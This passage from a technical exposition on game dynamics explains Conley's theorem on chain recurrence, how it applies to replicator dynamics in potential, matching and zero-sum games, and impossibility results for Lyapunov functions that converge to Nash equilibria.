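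Such games are uncommon among games with random payoffs. Gokhale and Traulsen find that about 24 per cent of four-player games with three strategies have two or more interior equilibria.

### What "no Lyapunov function" can mean

Even if relative entropy fails and no potential is known, some Lyapunov function exists. Charles Conley proved this in 1978 for all continuous flows on a closed, bounded state space. His theorem uses a loose notion of return called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if, for every time $T$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, one can start there and end there by repeatedly following the dynamics for at least time $T$ and then jumping a distance of at most $\varepsilon$.

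Papadimitriou and Piliouras compare the jumps to rounding errors in a simulation. A state is chain recurrent if an adversary who chooses the rounding errors can bring a simulation that starts there back to it, however accurate the computer. Two chain-recurrent states belong to the same component if the adversary can also bring the simulation from each to the other at any level of accuracy.

Conley's theorem says that every such flow has a continuous function that falls strictly along trajectories outside the chain-recurrent set. On that set the function is constant within each component and differs between components. How much it reveals depends on the size of the set:

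| Replicator dynamics with separate populations | Chain-recurrent states | Conley's function |
|---|---|---|
| Potential game | Only the rest points | Minus the potential, unless separate components tie |
| Two-action matching game, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ nonzero | The even mix, the two outcomes where all match, and the loop of six edges | $V$ or $-V$, depending on the sign of $\alpha$, adjusted because the two outcomes where all match tie |
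| Two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium | Every state | A constant |

Proving the potential-game entry takes more than the potential's steady rise. Papadimitriou and Piliouras recount a counterexample of Conley's, a square in which every boundary point is at rest and every interior point moves straight down. Height falls along every moving trajectory, yet small jumps along the boundary lead from the bottom back to the top, so every point is chain recurrent. This cannot happen in a potential game because the set of values $U$ takes at rest points has length zero. Between any two different values of $U$ there is therefore a level with no rest point on it. Play crosses that level at or above some minimum speed, and small enough jumps cannot carry it back.

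The entry for the matching game includes its three-player constant-sum version. In that version, summed relative entropy can rise or fall, so it is not a Lyapunov function, but another equally explicit function is.

In the zero-sum case, almost every state is Poincaré recurrent and therefore chain recurrent. The chain-recurrent set is closed, so it contains all the other states as well. In matching pennies, small jumps can move play from one orbit to the next, all the way from the even mix to the corners. Relative entropy is constant along each exact orbit, but these jumps can change it. The same reasoning shows that every state is chain recurrent in every harmonic game.

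All states of a game can be chain recurrent even if the game has no conserved quantity. Biggar and Shames prove that this happens whenever following the arrows of the preference graph can take you from any outcome to any other. Rock-paper-scissors between two separate players has this property for any positive prize and loss, since the arrows depend only on which payoff is larger. When the prize and loss differ, the summed relative entropy rises and falls, and Conley's function is constant.

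### Functions that fall everywhere except at equilibria

Conley's function stops falling on the chain-recurrent set, which can contain much more than the Nash equilibria. Changing the dynamics does not always help. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, consider all continuous rules under which play stays put at every equilibrium. They ask for a continuous function that falls at every other state and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. For the following two-player game, no rule has one:

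| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop of six line segments. If such a function existed, all play would approach the loop, and after enough time the dynamics would carry every state into a thin tube around it. The state space has no holes, so the loop can be shrunk to a point within it. The dynamics leave every point of the loop in place, so applying them for long enough to each stage of the shrinking would shrink the loop to a point inside the tube. That is impossible because the loop goes around the tube's hole.

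Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) find numerically in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that the obstacle persists for approximate equilibria, with tolerances up to about 0.09 when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs coincide exactly in ways that almost no games' payoffs do. For a nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that does converge. The rule moves every state straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed that drops to zero at the other equilibria. The distance to the chosen equilibrium is the Lyapunov function. Unlike the replicator dynamics, this rule requires someone to find an equilibrium before play begins.

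Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the straight-line rule works even for the degenerate game if the function may take different values at connected equilibria. They argue that the difficulty is computing the direction in which to move, which is as hard as finding an equilibrium, and no fast general method is known for that. They also prove that if a rule converged in this weaker sense in every game, and a computer could quickly calculate both its steps and its Lyapunov function, then two classes of computational problems, PPAD and CLS, would be the same. Computer scientists expect these classes to differ.
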